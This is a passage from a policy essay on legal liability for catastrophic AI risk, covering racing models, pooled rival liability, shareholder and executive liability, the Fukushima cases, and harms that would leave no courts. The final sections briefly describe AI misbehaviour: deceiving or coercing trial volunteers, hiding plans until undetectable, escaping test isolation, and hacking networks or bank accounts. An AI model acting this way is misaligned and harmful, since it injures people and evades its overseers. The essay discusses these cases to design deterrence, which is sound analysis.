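This model doesn't include lawsuits, but damages are easy to add. Suppose the team that causes a disaster must also pay half of what success is worth, the same ratio as $100 billion to $200 billion. Two fully hostile teams then choose s = 0.83, and the chance of disaster drops from 50% to 17%. Damages reduce risk far more here than in the two-firm game because a team must accept one extra point of disaster risk for each point it adds to its chance of winning, whereas the firm in that game gains 20 points for 4 points of risk. The effect of damages therefore depends heavily on how much of a lead a developer can gain by taking risks, and nobody has a good measurement of that for AI.

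Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to put into making their AI more capable. The labs race both because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. With illustrative numbers, the racing labs get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%.

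Liability would act mainly on the danger that labs ignore, but Gan finds that the contest for the prize matters more. Removing the contest before the other forces closes over 90% of the gap in risk, though the contest explains only 65% when he averages over the order of removal. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These shares are fairly uncertain, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes the labs race at the speed he assumed, and so attributes to the contest everything the other forces don't explain. He also counts only the labs' own losses, and full liability to the public would give them much more to lose.

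*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms and finds the same pattern as the game with liability on both sides. Firms race when the hazard is low, slow down together when it is high, and may do either in between. Making them bear some of society's losses favors slowing down, but they also need to see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms would stop if their rivals stopped, but poor monitoring turns this into a contest over who gives up first. Liability may make monitoring worse, since Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks.

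*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from people playing such a race. In its two-player game, unsafe moves were faster and had higher payoffs, but they increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning, roughly as strict liability would. Players who fell behind chose unsafe moves anyway. The game was stylized, so it is only weak evidence of how large the effect would be among companies.

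### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic on its own postponed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of building it) by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment between the model's behavior and its developers' intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

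Forecasters expect the delay to matter much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that it will push back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic kept doing research during the delay, and much of the progress at the frontier comes from research. Lifland expects more from a rule that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, which he estimates would delay the full automation of that research by about two months.

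Anthropic had itself played down what one company could do, saying that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted by Downes 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei thinks a company can influence its rivals by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them, and says those companies nearly always became more interested in it. If he's right, rivals match each other to some extent, which is the case where taking care is worthwhile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company trying to lead on safety this way also pulls the others into racing faster.

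Amodei presented the delay as holding the company to a higher standard, so it is not evidence that liability works. It does show that a leading developer can tolerate some restraint, at least for a few weeks.

### The rival as a defense in court

Suppose the fast firm wins, its system causes the catastrophe, and the firm argues in court that its rival would have built the same thing a month later. Plaintiffs normally have to prove but-for causation, meaning that they would not have suffered the harm if the defendant had not acted as it did. The firm's argument usually fails because the test concerns the harm these plaintiffs actually suffered, and the rival's system, a different one released at a different time, would probably have hurt nobody. In the game, had the firm built carefully, the chance of a catastrophe from either firm would have been 3.8%. The plaintiffs would therefore have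 had about a 96% chance of being fine, and they need to show only that this outcome was more likely than not.

Courts sometimes hold a defendant liable even when the harm would have happened anyway. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each avoid liability by blaming the other. A developer who argues that a rival would have built the system anyway has a weaker excuse than the railway did, because the rival never built its system, while the second fire did burn.

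Courts can still reduce damages to account for harm that would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed an electric wire and died. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that if the fall would have killed or crippled him, the company owed only for the additional loss the shock caused. To use this rule, a developer would have to show that a rival's catastrophe was already about to strike the same victims.

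The defense is stronger in two situations. The first is misuse, where a criminal uses one company's model to plan an attack. If an equally helpful rival model was available at the time, a court might doubt that the first model made any difference. The second is when all developers share a flaw. If every system of a certain capability would have failed in the same way, a rival would likely have caused a catastrophe anyway, and the 96% figure no longer applies.

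A developer is not liable for only provoking others into hurrying. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes details of its model and training, which helps lagging labs catch up and pushes the leaders to move faster with less caution. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold that company liable for the consequences, because the causal chain is too long. Each of the other labs also made its own decision and is responsible for its own system.

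This leaves a firm that starts a race liable for only part of the risk it adds. In the earlier case, each firm has $1.5 trillion at stake and both are building carefully. If one speeds up, the other does too, and the total risk rises from 1% to 5%. The firm that moved first is liable only for the 2.5% that comes from its own system.

### Making rivals pay for each other

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other developers should have to cover the rest, in shares based on how risky each of them is. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the policyholders of an insurer that fails. He hopes developers would then watch one another, share safety tools and perhaps insure each other, as many large American law firms do.

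The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. Friedman's main reply is that rivals should pay only after the responsible firm has lost everything it has. This works in the two-firm game, where a firm that causes a catastrophe still loses its full $100 billion. He admits that bankrupting a developer close to a safety breakthrough might be a mistake, and suggests that earlier help could come as loans. He also argues that moral hazard already exists, since the public bears whatever a bankrupt firm can't pay, and that rivals are better placed than the public to push back. However, rivals couldn't do much without a right to inspect each other.

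The race creates a different problem for the proposal. Suppose each firm must pay up to $100 billion of what the other can't. The careful firm now loses $100 billion whether its own system or its rival's causes the catastrophe, so only the total risk matters to it. Speeding up raises that total by only 1.2 percentage points. This adds $1.2 billion to the firm's expected liability, compared with $2.2 billion under ordinary liability, so the proposal weakens its incentive to slow down unilaterally.

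Risk-based shares could fix this. If building carefully halved the firm's share of a rival's shortfall to $50 billion, building fast would cost it about $3 billion. But the measures Friedman suggests, which are computing power, the number of model parameters and AI revenue, mostly track size. A firm could skip half its safety tests without changing any of these measures. A mutual insurer that inspected its members could do better. Trout also favors a mutual for catastrophic risks, which the law would push the major developers to set up.

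Friedman's scheme does better at encouraging cooperation. If both firms switched from fast to careful, each would save $4 billion of expected payments, twice as much as under ordinary liability. But each would still gain about $37 billion by breaking an agreement to be careful, so the agreement would need enforcement. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would survive antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, but would add an exemption to be sure. An agreement to delay products would probably need the exemption more than an agreement to share tools would.

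Sharing tools looks like the more realistic benefit because no firm has to give up its place in the race. If a firm gave its rival a tool that cut the rival's risk from 5% to 3%, the firm would save $1 billion in expected payments for the rival's catastrophes, whereas under ordinary liability it would save nothing.

Other proposals spread liability differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), another model bill, would authorize joint and several liability along the chain of companies behind an AI product, so victims could collect full damages from any company held liable. Unlike Friedman's scheme, it would not reach competitors that had nothing to do with the harmful model. Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, wants responsibility apportioned by fault, which is hard to reconcile with charging a careful developer for a rival's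 disaster.

Even if everyone contributed, the pool would be small compared with the worst harms. The resources of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI listed earlier total a little under $900 billion, about 6% of the official value of a million lives, and collecting all of it would bankrupt all four companies.

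## Making shareholders, directors and executives pay

Even a pool of all the large developers' money would leave most of the harm from a catastrophe uncompensated, because it would contain only what the companies own. Their shareholders, directors and executives also have personal wealth, and the law lets them keep nearly all of it however much harm the companies do.

### Limited liability and the corporate veil

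Under limited liability, someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose only that $1,000, however much the company owes. The rule also protects companies that own shares, so a parent company can usually let a subsidiary fail without paying the subsidiary's victims.

Courts make an exception to limited liability when they pierce the corporate veil, ordering the owners to pay the company's debts. The tests vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the owner treated the company as an extension of itself, for example by mixing their money, and that keeping the two separate would result in fraud or injustice. LoPucki (2026) writes in *Against Limited Liability* that giving a company too little money to pay its victims isn't enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man owned ten small taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and New York's highest court ruled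 that these facts alone did not make him liable. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in April 2026 that nobody knows when or why a court will pierce the veil.

Piercing the corporate veil barely matters for the largest developers. Weinstein (2000), in *Limited Liability in California*, cites a 1991 survey by Robert Thompson that found no case in which a court had held shareholders of a publicly traded company liable for its debts. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, would withdraw limited liability from owners whose business is likely to injure others and who fail to provide reasonable insurance or reserves. This test would be hard to apply to a developer that has $100 billion and could do $10 trillion of harm, because no insurer sells that much cover.

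The classic defense of limited liability is that large companies need it to raise money from strangers. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) credits Henry Manne with the argument that wealthy people would avoid small investments if every share put their whole fortune at risk. They would hold shares in fewer companies and watch each more closely.

### Charging shareholders in proportion

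Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, reply that this depends on how the law divides the debt. Suppose a hotel fire does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. A rich investor owns 5% of the company, and two hoteliers with no money own the rest. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the whole $200 million from the investor. Under pro rata liability, which Hansmann and Kraakman propose, the investor would owe 5%, or $10 million.

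Pro rata liability removes most of Manne's problem. What shareholders risk depends on how much they invested, so they don't need to know how rich the other shareholders are, and they can spread the risk by owning many companies. The victims bear whatever the hoteliers can't pay.

The proposal covers only torts. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, because these creditors can refuse to deal with a company or charge it more. The proposal would also let them collect from the company before tort victims do, since the victims could turn to the shareholders. At a developer like Anthropic, which has some $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, much of the company's cash could therefore go to its suppliers.

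Shareholders would try to sell before they had to pay, so the law has to fix the date on which owning shares makes someone liable. Hansmann and Kraakman choose the earliest of three moments: when victims file their claims, when managers first learn that claims are very likely, and when the company dissolves without a successor. An investor who sold a year before a disaster would owe nothing, but the buyer would have taken on the risk and should have paid less for the shares.

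They expect managers to respond because a company's share price would fall when its activities became more dangerous. If managers ignored the price, the company would still pay more to raise money, so investors would put less into dangerous industries. This second effect could matter for AI developers, which raise very large sums from outside investors.

### California before 1931

From 1849 to 1931, California shareholders were liable for all their companies' debts in proportion to their holdings. *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2003) found no sign that share prices changed when the state adopted limited liability, and at best weak evidence that the rate of company formation did. *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers* (Weinstein 2005) concluded that it was lawyers who had wanted the change.

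Other companies operated without full limited liability. American Express shareholders had pro rata liability until 1965, and Grossman (1995) found that the shares traded regularly among a diverse group of owners in the 1950s. Investors did not seem to regard them as especially risky. Until 1935, shareholders in national banks could owe an additional sum linked to the bank's original capital.

This history is good evidence that a stock market can function when shareholders owe company debts, but it is weak evidence about deterrence, because lawsuits large enough to bankrupt a big company were almost unknown in 1931. Most of the debts that Californian shareholders risked paying were owed to lenders and suppliers, who could adjust their terms when the law changed. Investors in a developer that might kill a million people would risk owing far more.

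### How much more victims could collect

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. If OpenAI caused $1 trillion of harm and paid $122 billion of it, a 27% shareholder would owe about $237 billion of the rest under the pro rata rule. Microsoft could pay that, but it would lose most of its net assets, which were about $343 billion in mid-2025.

A hypothetical developer shows how much all the shareholders together might pay. It can pay $100 billion itself, and investors value it at $1.5 trillion. Two technology companies each own 15% and each have net assets of $415 billion. Pension and mutual funds own 45% and keep 2.5% of their money in the developer. The founders own 10% of the shares but have most of the votes, and they have $10 billion of wealth outside the company. The remaining 15% belongs to people and funds that an American court can't reach.

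After a $1 trillion catastrophe, the shareholders would owe $900 billion. The two technology companies would pay $270 billion and the funds $405 billion. The founders would owe $90 billion but pay only $10 billion, because their shares would be worthless. Including the developer's $100 billion, the victims would get $785 billion. The table compares this with current law and with a rule that charges only the people in control.

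| Harm | Developer alone | All shareholders, pro rata | Developer and controlling founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% | 93% | 55% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 79% | 11% |
| $13.7 trillion (a million deaths at the official value) | 0.7% | 52% | 0.8% |

Pro rata liability therefore raises far more than any company, insurer or pool of rivals could. But the 52% is optimistic, because both technology companies would lose everything and the funds would have to sell 23% of all they own in a market that had just suffered a catastrophe. Hansmann and Kraakman assumed that even a catastrophic judgment would rarely exceed five times a public company's value, at which point someone with 5% of their savings in the company would lose a quarter of those savings. Here the judgment is nine times the company's value. However, Hansmann and Kraakman would also pass the debt through the technology companies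 to those companies' own shareholders, which would increase the amount raised.

If shareholders are liable, they can pay no more than their wealth, and some harms would exceed even that. All the world's households own roughly $500 trillion, which is about what 36 million deaths would cost at the official value of a statistical life.

The pro rata rule would also greatly increase the incentive to take care. Suppose a precaution would halve a 0.1% yearly chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. It is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the developer, which can't lose more than $100 billion. Under the pro rata rule, it is worth about $390 million to the developer and its shareholders together. But the founders decide whether to take the precaution, and they would lose little more under this rule than they do now. The other shareholders would have to influence them by withholding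 money or insisting on safety conditions before investing.

### Shares that move out of reach

Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, objected that unlimited shareholder liability would change who owned shares in dangerous companies without making anyone pay. Investors whom courts can't reach would buy those shares, which would be worth more to them because they could avoid the liability. Everyone else would hold shares in safer companies, and both groups could trade other securities to get the mix of risks they wanted.

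The more likely a catastrophe is, the more strongly shares would move to investors who are out of reach of liability. At a 0.1% yearly chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe, the shareholders' expected bill is $900 million a year, or 0.06% of the developer's value. An investor who would have to pay it, and who discounts at 10%, would offer about 0.6% less for the shares than one who is out of reach. That gap seems too small to change who owns most of the shares. At a 1% chance, the gap is about 6%, which is worth $90 billion to investors who can avoid the bill. So evasion would be worst at the companies that most need deterring.

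A dangerous company could also raise money by selling securities that behave like shares but are legally something else, such as bonds that convert into shares. Or a bank could create a fund that owned only one company's stock and sold debt and options to investors. Hansmann and Kraakman answer in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992) that courts could treat such securities as shares, and that no court would take the fund at face value.

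Hansmann and Kraakman admit that foreign owners are the harder problem. Sovereign wealth funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have invested in leading American developers, and a judgment against one might be difficult to enforce. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that in risky industries, at least 60% of the owners should be American residents, institutions with substantial American assets, or residents of countries that accept American judgments by treaty. A company could avoid the rule by buying a lot of insurance.

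This rule would help quite a lot in the case of the hypothetical developer. If unreachable owners' stake rose from 15% to 80%, and only the founders and a 10% investor remained, victims of the $1 trillion catastrophe would get about $200 billion. If the law capped that stake at 40%, victims would get about $560 billion. The founders count toward the other 60% because they are American residents, although they can't pay their share.

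Another proposal, in Valaquenta's *Of Equitable Liability* (2026), would keep limited liability but charge shareholders for it. They would have to buy renewable certificates from regulated underwriters, who would pay for harm beyond the company's means. Investors could see from the price how dangerous the underwriters thought the company was. But the underwriters would need enough capital to pay for a catastrophe, a difficulty that insurers and buyers of catastrophe bonds also face.

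### Charging whoever is in control

LoPucki would keep limited liability for ordinary shareholders but make the people or companies in control liable without limit. This extends Nina Mendelson's 2002 proposal for controlling shareholders to controllers who own no shares. Liability would fall on whoever was in control when the wrongful act took place, even if the harm came later. A founder who sold the company after it trained a dangerous model would still be liable if the model then caused a disaster.

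Victims could usually collect in one lawsuit instead of thousands. LoPucki would reach foreign owners by requiring controllers everywhere to accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States, and would bar those who left a judgment unpaid from the American market.

The rule would work well against a company that puts its dangerous work in a subsidiary. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and might escape xAI's debts today, but under the rule it would have to pay them as xAI's controller. The rule would raise much less from a founder-controlled developer, as the table shows, because founders tend to hold most of their wealth in the company that failed. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has most of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares, and most of his fortune is in those shares.

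LoPucki names AI among the technologies that make the reform urgent, and predicts that companies using them will by design have neither the ability nor the intention to pay. This may describe smaller AI developers, or a subsidiary that a large company creates to run a risky project, but it doesn't describe the leading developers, which have tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Large investors without control would owe nothing under LoPucki's rule or under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill excludes passive investors, lenders and individual board members who don't have day-to-day managerial authority over building or releasing models. It includes anyone who controls the developer through such authority. A court could read this to cover a parent company and even a chief executive who personally directs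 training. But a parent that left those decisions to the subsidiary's managers would probably escape liability, so the bill gives parents a reason to supervise less.

### What directors and executives already risk

Limited liability protects people as owners, but it does not excuse their own torts. A chief executive who personally orders an unsafe release could be liable to the people it injures. Victims have to show what the executive did or decided, because holding the office isn't enough. They usually sue only the company, which has more money and is responsible for its employees' actions.

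Directors also owe their company a duty to oversee it. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks, or knowingly ignore its reports. Ordinary carelessness is not enough to breach it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

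The company or its shareholders can sue over this duty, but victims can't, and any money goes to the company. Boeing's directors settled such a suit in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and insurers paid Boeing the $237.5 million. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but only shareholders can enforce that requirement under Delaware law.

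Executives rarely pay from their own pockets. A company may reimburse them for what they owe to outsiders if they acted in good faith, and liability insurance can cover much of what the company may not reimburse. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in 2006 that outside directors of public companies (those who are not also executives) had made personal payments in only 13 cases since 1980. To deter executives by putting their personal wealth at risk, a law would therefore have to forbid both reimbursement and insurance.

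Criminal law can reach executives more directly. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore food warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, but not that he meant any harm or took part. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to act. He was fined $250. Two egg executives convicted on this basis after a salmonella outbreak were sentenced to three months in prison in 2015. The doctrine mainly covers food and drugs, and no comparable federal statute exists for AI models.

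### Why a small sum can deter

Putting an executive's whole fortune at risk could change what the company does, even though the money would compensate almost none of the victims of a catastrophe. The firm discussed earlier has $10 billion and could halve a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. That precaution is worth $50 million to society and $5 million to the firm. If the chief executive has $50 million and would lose all of it in the disaster, the precaution reduces the executive's expected loss by $25,000.

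The firm pays for the precaution, however, and an executive whose bonus is 0.1% of profits loses only $1,000 for each $1 million the firm spends on safety. The executive will therefore approve the precaution at any price up to $25 million. Taking the executive's $50 million would pay for 0.05% of the harm, but the threat of losing it makes the firm willing to spend five times as much on prevention.

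A prison sentence works the same way. If an executive dreads a year in prison as much as losing $50 million, a law that imposed that sentence after a disaster would deter them as much as the loss would, without compensating anyone. Neither insurers nor employers can serve the sentence for the executive, and a court can still impose it after the executive has left the company.

Both threats are crude because what an executive stands to lose doesn't reflect the size of the harm. An executive who would lose everything after 1,000 deaths has no further personal reason to prevent a million. Their effect also depends on the executive's own view of the danger, so someone who treats a 0.1% chance as zero will ignore them.

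### The Fukushima executives

The largest attempt to make executives pay came after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Shareholders of the plant's operator, TEPCO, sued five former officials on the company's behalf. The shareholders first sought 22 trillion yen (Fortune, 2022). The money would have gone to TEPCO, so it would have reached the accident's victims only indirectly.

The main dispute was whether the executives could have foreseen the tsunami. In 2002 a government body had put the chance of a large tsunami earthquake along a wide stretch of Japan's Pacific coast, including the sea off Fukushima, at about 20% within 30 years. The 2008 calculation that waves could reach 15.7 meters at the plant was based on this forecast. According to Greens Japan's *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a protest by a Japanese political party, managers noted that experts disagreed about the forecast, asked an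 academic society to study it, and built nothing in the meantime.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five defendants to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen, about $94 billion. It did not hold the fifth, a former director of the plant, responsible. The judge said the four had "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility", as Yamaguchi (2022) reported in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*. The court found that TEPCO could have completed protective work in about two years and had already made some rooms at the plant watertight, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

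If each of the four executives had owned $10 million, together they could have paid about 0.04% of the award. The other 99.96% would have compensated no one and added no deterrence, because the executives would already have lost everything they owned.

On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court canceled the whole award and rejected the shareholders' request to raise the claim to 23.4 trillion yen, according to its judgment, published by the Courts of Japan. The judges found that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). But they also wrote that a nuclear accident could lead to the collapse of the country and that the former executives bore a heavy social responsibility. The shareholders could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

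The criminal case had failed three months earlier, on March 5, 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former vice presidents on charges of professional negligence resulting in death and injury, as CNIC's *News Watch* reported. A third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024. In the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, criminal law scholar Maeda (2025) writes that the acquittals are what one would expect from earlier Japanese cases.

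By mid-2025, no executive had been made to pay anything or go to prison for an accident with an estimated cost of 23.4 trillion yen. Thirteen years of litigation were surely unpleasant for the defendants, and an executive in 2022 could reasonably have thought that the personal risk was real. But the two courts reached opposite results from the same forecast, so executives can't tell in advance how strong a warning has to be to make them liable. Experts disagree far more about AI than about earthquakes, and an AI executive sued on similar grounds could point to many respected scientists who had thought a catastrophe impossible.

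### Overcaution, departures and scapegoats

The executive who would approve a $25 million precaution would be spending other people's money. With $500 million at stake instead of $50 million, they would approve anything up to $250 million, five times what the precaution is worth. Executives might also refuse to release very beneficial models, since they personally gain little from the benefits. Some overcaution may be acceptable if the harm is irreversible, but much of it could be paperwork that protects the executive in court without making the model safer.

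Hansmann and Kraakman worry that executives would probably resign if they had to pay whatever their company couldn't. Those who stayed might be people with little to lose, who would run extreme risks in return for a very high salary.

The people who left would tend to be the ones who took the danger seriously. Suppose a job puts $50 million of personal wealth at risk. A candidate who thinks the yearly chance of disaster is 1% will want an extra $500,000 a year, while one who thinks it is 0.01% will want only $5,000, so the optimist is cheaper to hire. The threat of prison could have the same effect, and a company racing its competitors might prefer an optimist anyway. Applying the same rule to all developers would not help, because they would all be hiring from the same candidates.

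A penalty can also fall on the wrong person. Hundreds of people shape a frontier model, and a company that fears prosecution could give formal responsibility to a safety officer who has no power to stop a release. The *Park* rule reduces this danger by excusing defendants who were powerless to prevent the violation. Britain goes further by requiring banks to file a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, which establishes who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A similar rule for AI could require developers to name the person who can halt a training run, but it would make little sense unless that person could overrule the founders.

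Hansmann and Kraakman accept that penalties on individuals, including criminal ones, may be necessary for serious offenses that are hard to detect, but they think such penalties are too costly to be a general replacement for the company's own liability. Individual penalties and company liability can work together. An executive who might go to prison has a reason to resist a company that wants to hurry, and the company, if it must pay for harm, still has a reason to stop an overcautious executive from wasting money on excessive precautions.

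### Criminal liability for AI in the Senate

A bipartisan bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make the makers and users of advanced models criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

Making only the company criminally liable would add less deterrence than it appears to, because a court can't imprison a company and a fine comes out of the same limited assets that victims are claiming. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no individual. Criminal liability for executives would add the threat of prison, which doesn't depend on how much money the company has.

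The effect of criminal liability would depend on what prosecutors had to prove. If they had to prove that an executive knew an agent was likely to break into other people's systems, executives would be safer not finding out. Under the *Park* standard, ignorance would be no defense for an executive with the authority to prevent the attack, so executives would have a reason to ask for tests and read the results. But that standard is also more likely to punish someone who made a reasonable decision.

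One advantage of starting with hacking by agents is that it happens often. A few prosecutions could convince executives that the threat of prosecution was real, and would show courts how to assign responsibility inside a developer. A penalty that applied only to catastrophes could do neither until after the first one.

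## Harms that would end the courts

An executive has reason to fear prison or financial ruin only if a court will still exist to impose them. Some of the outcomes people fear most from AI would leave no courts, so skeptics argue that the threat of liability for those outcomes cannot deter anyone.

1. Liability deters an outcome only through the judgment that a company expects to pay if it happens.
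2. A judgment requires a living claimant and a working court.
3. Human extinction would leave no claimants, and a social collapse could leave no courts.
4. So a company expects to pay nothing for either outcome, and liability gives it no reason to prevent them.

Weil, who wants liability at the center of AI governance, accepts that this is true of ordinary compensatory damages.

### Why larger payments do not help

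If a company had more assets or its shareholders were personally liable, victims' families could collect more after a disaster that killed a million people, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

Courts can multiply damages to make up for victims who don't sue, but no multiplier works if nobody will sue. A small chance that the courts survive doesn't help much. If a disaster caused $1 trillion in harm and left a 1 in 20 chance of a working court, damages would have to be $20 trillion to offset the 19 in 20 chance that the company pays nothing, and no company could pay that.

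Insurance fails for the same reason. An insurer would never have to pay a claim after extinction, so its fair premium for that risk is zero, and it has no reason to ask what the company is doing about it. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

Unlike extinction, social collapse might leave courts working in another country where the company has assets, or courts might return after some years. But the prospect of a judgment decades away costs a company little today, and a company whose customers and banks had collapsed would probably have little left to seize. The expected payment for a collapse is therefore small, but not zero.

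### The people in charge would die too

Extinction would kill a company's leaders too, but fear for their own lives gives them much less reason to be careful than the size of the harm would justify. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gives the example of a system with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world.

At the official value of a life, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of about $110 quadrillion. A one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $110 billion, more than twice the expected gain of $50 billion, even without counting people not yet born. A chief executive who valued their own life at the official rate would pay about $14 to avoid a one in a million chance of dying.

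Filan replied that many people put the chance of doom from AI as a whole above 10%. Anyone who believes that has a strong selfish reason to be careful, so the problem may be that some developers don't believe it. Weil conceded that liability alone would do little to deter a company that dismisses the danger, and said compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision maker. This is a good answer for harms that an insurer would have to pay for, but not for extinction, because no insurer would be left to pay.

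### Precautions that work against both

The skeptics also overlook precautions that a company takes because it is liable for ordinary accidents. For example, isolating test systems may stop an AI agent from breaking into a customer's network and also stop a more capable agent from escaping.

How much this helps depends on what other precautions a company could buy. Suppose it faces a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion accident, and isolation costing $8 million a year would halve both that chance and the chance of extinction. Isolation saves $10 million a year in expected damages, so the company buys it. Now suppose a $3 million filter also halves the chance of the accident but does nothing about extinction. The company buys the filter first. Isolation would then save only another $5 million, less than it costs, so the company skips it and the chance of extinction doesn't change.

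Weil told Filan he worries that companies might fix the small failures without solving the catastrophic one. Nobody knows how common such partial fixes are. With AI, the worry seems reasonable, since training a model not to do something embarrassing is much easier than finding out what caused the behavior.

### Raising damages for near misses

Weil and the economist Robin Hanson would both raise the damages for lesser harms that resemble a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug trial deceives or coerces people into joining, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it adds the expected harm of $2 billion as punitive damages. Weil would add more in cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Hanson's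 version, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, limits the jury's discretion with a formula, (M + H) × Fᴺ. H is the victims' harm, M and F are numbers fixed in advance, and N counts how many of eight warning signs, such as deception or self-improvement, contributed to the harm. With M at $10 million, F at 3 and four warning signs, damages for the drug trial's $10 million of harm would be $1.6 billion. The main difficulty is that nobody has a reliable way to arrive at a figure like 0.2%, and Weil thinks Hanson avoids this only by giving equal weight to eight factors that are often matters of degree. Existing law is another obstacle, because American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to let them reach a high multiple of compensation. In Weil's example they would be 200 times compensation. Weil doesn't expect courts to change this on their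 own and looks to legislatures instead.

### Whether smaller harms come first

These proposals work only if a dangerous system is likely to do some lesser harm before a catastrophe. Hanson expects that it would, because the runaway scenario he considers requires many things to go wrong together. Cases that stop short of catastrophe, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, should be much more common.

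Filan was less sure, because a capable enough system might behave well until it could get away with something terrible. Weil replied that such a system might still act too early, since waiting gives its developers time to retrain it and change its goals. Or it might have a narrow goal, like finishing the drug trial, and not care about getting caught. He accepts that if companies can be confident there will be no near misses, other policies have to deal with the risk.

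The less likely a near miss is, the larger the award has to be. If the system in the drug trial had only a 10% chance of causing a lesser harm, a $2 billion award would leave the developer expecting to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to match the risk. At a 1% chance it would have to be $200 billion, which few companies could pay. So near misses have to be fairly likely for such awards to work. Weil is right, though, that they need not actually happen, because a company that expects to pay for one has a reason to prevent it.

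In 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had to invent a case of a model misbehaving on its own, in which a user tells it to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. By 2026, AI agents were entering outside systems without permission, which is the conduct that Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill addresses. These intrusions are some evidence that dangerous behavior appears on a small scale first. They are weaker evidence about a future model that is good at hiding, because intrusions that nobody notices are not counted.

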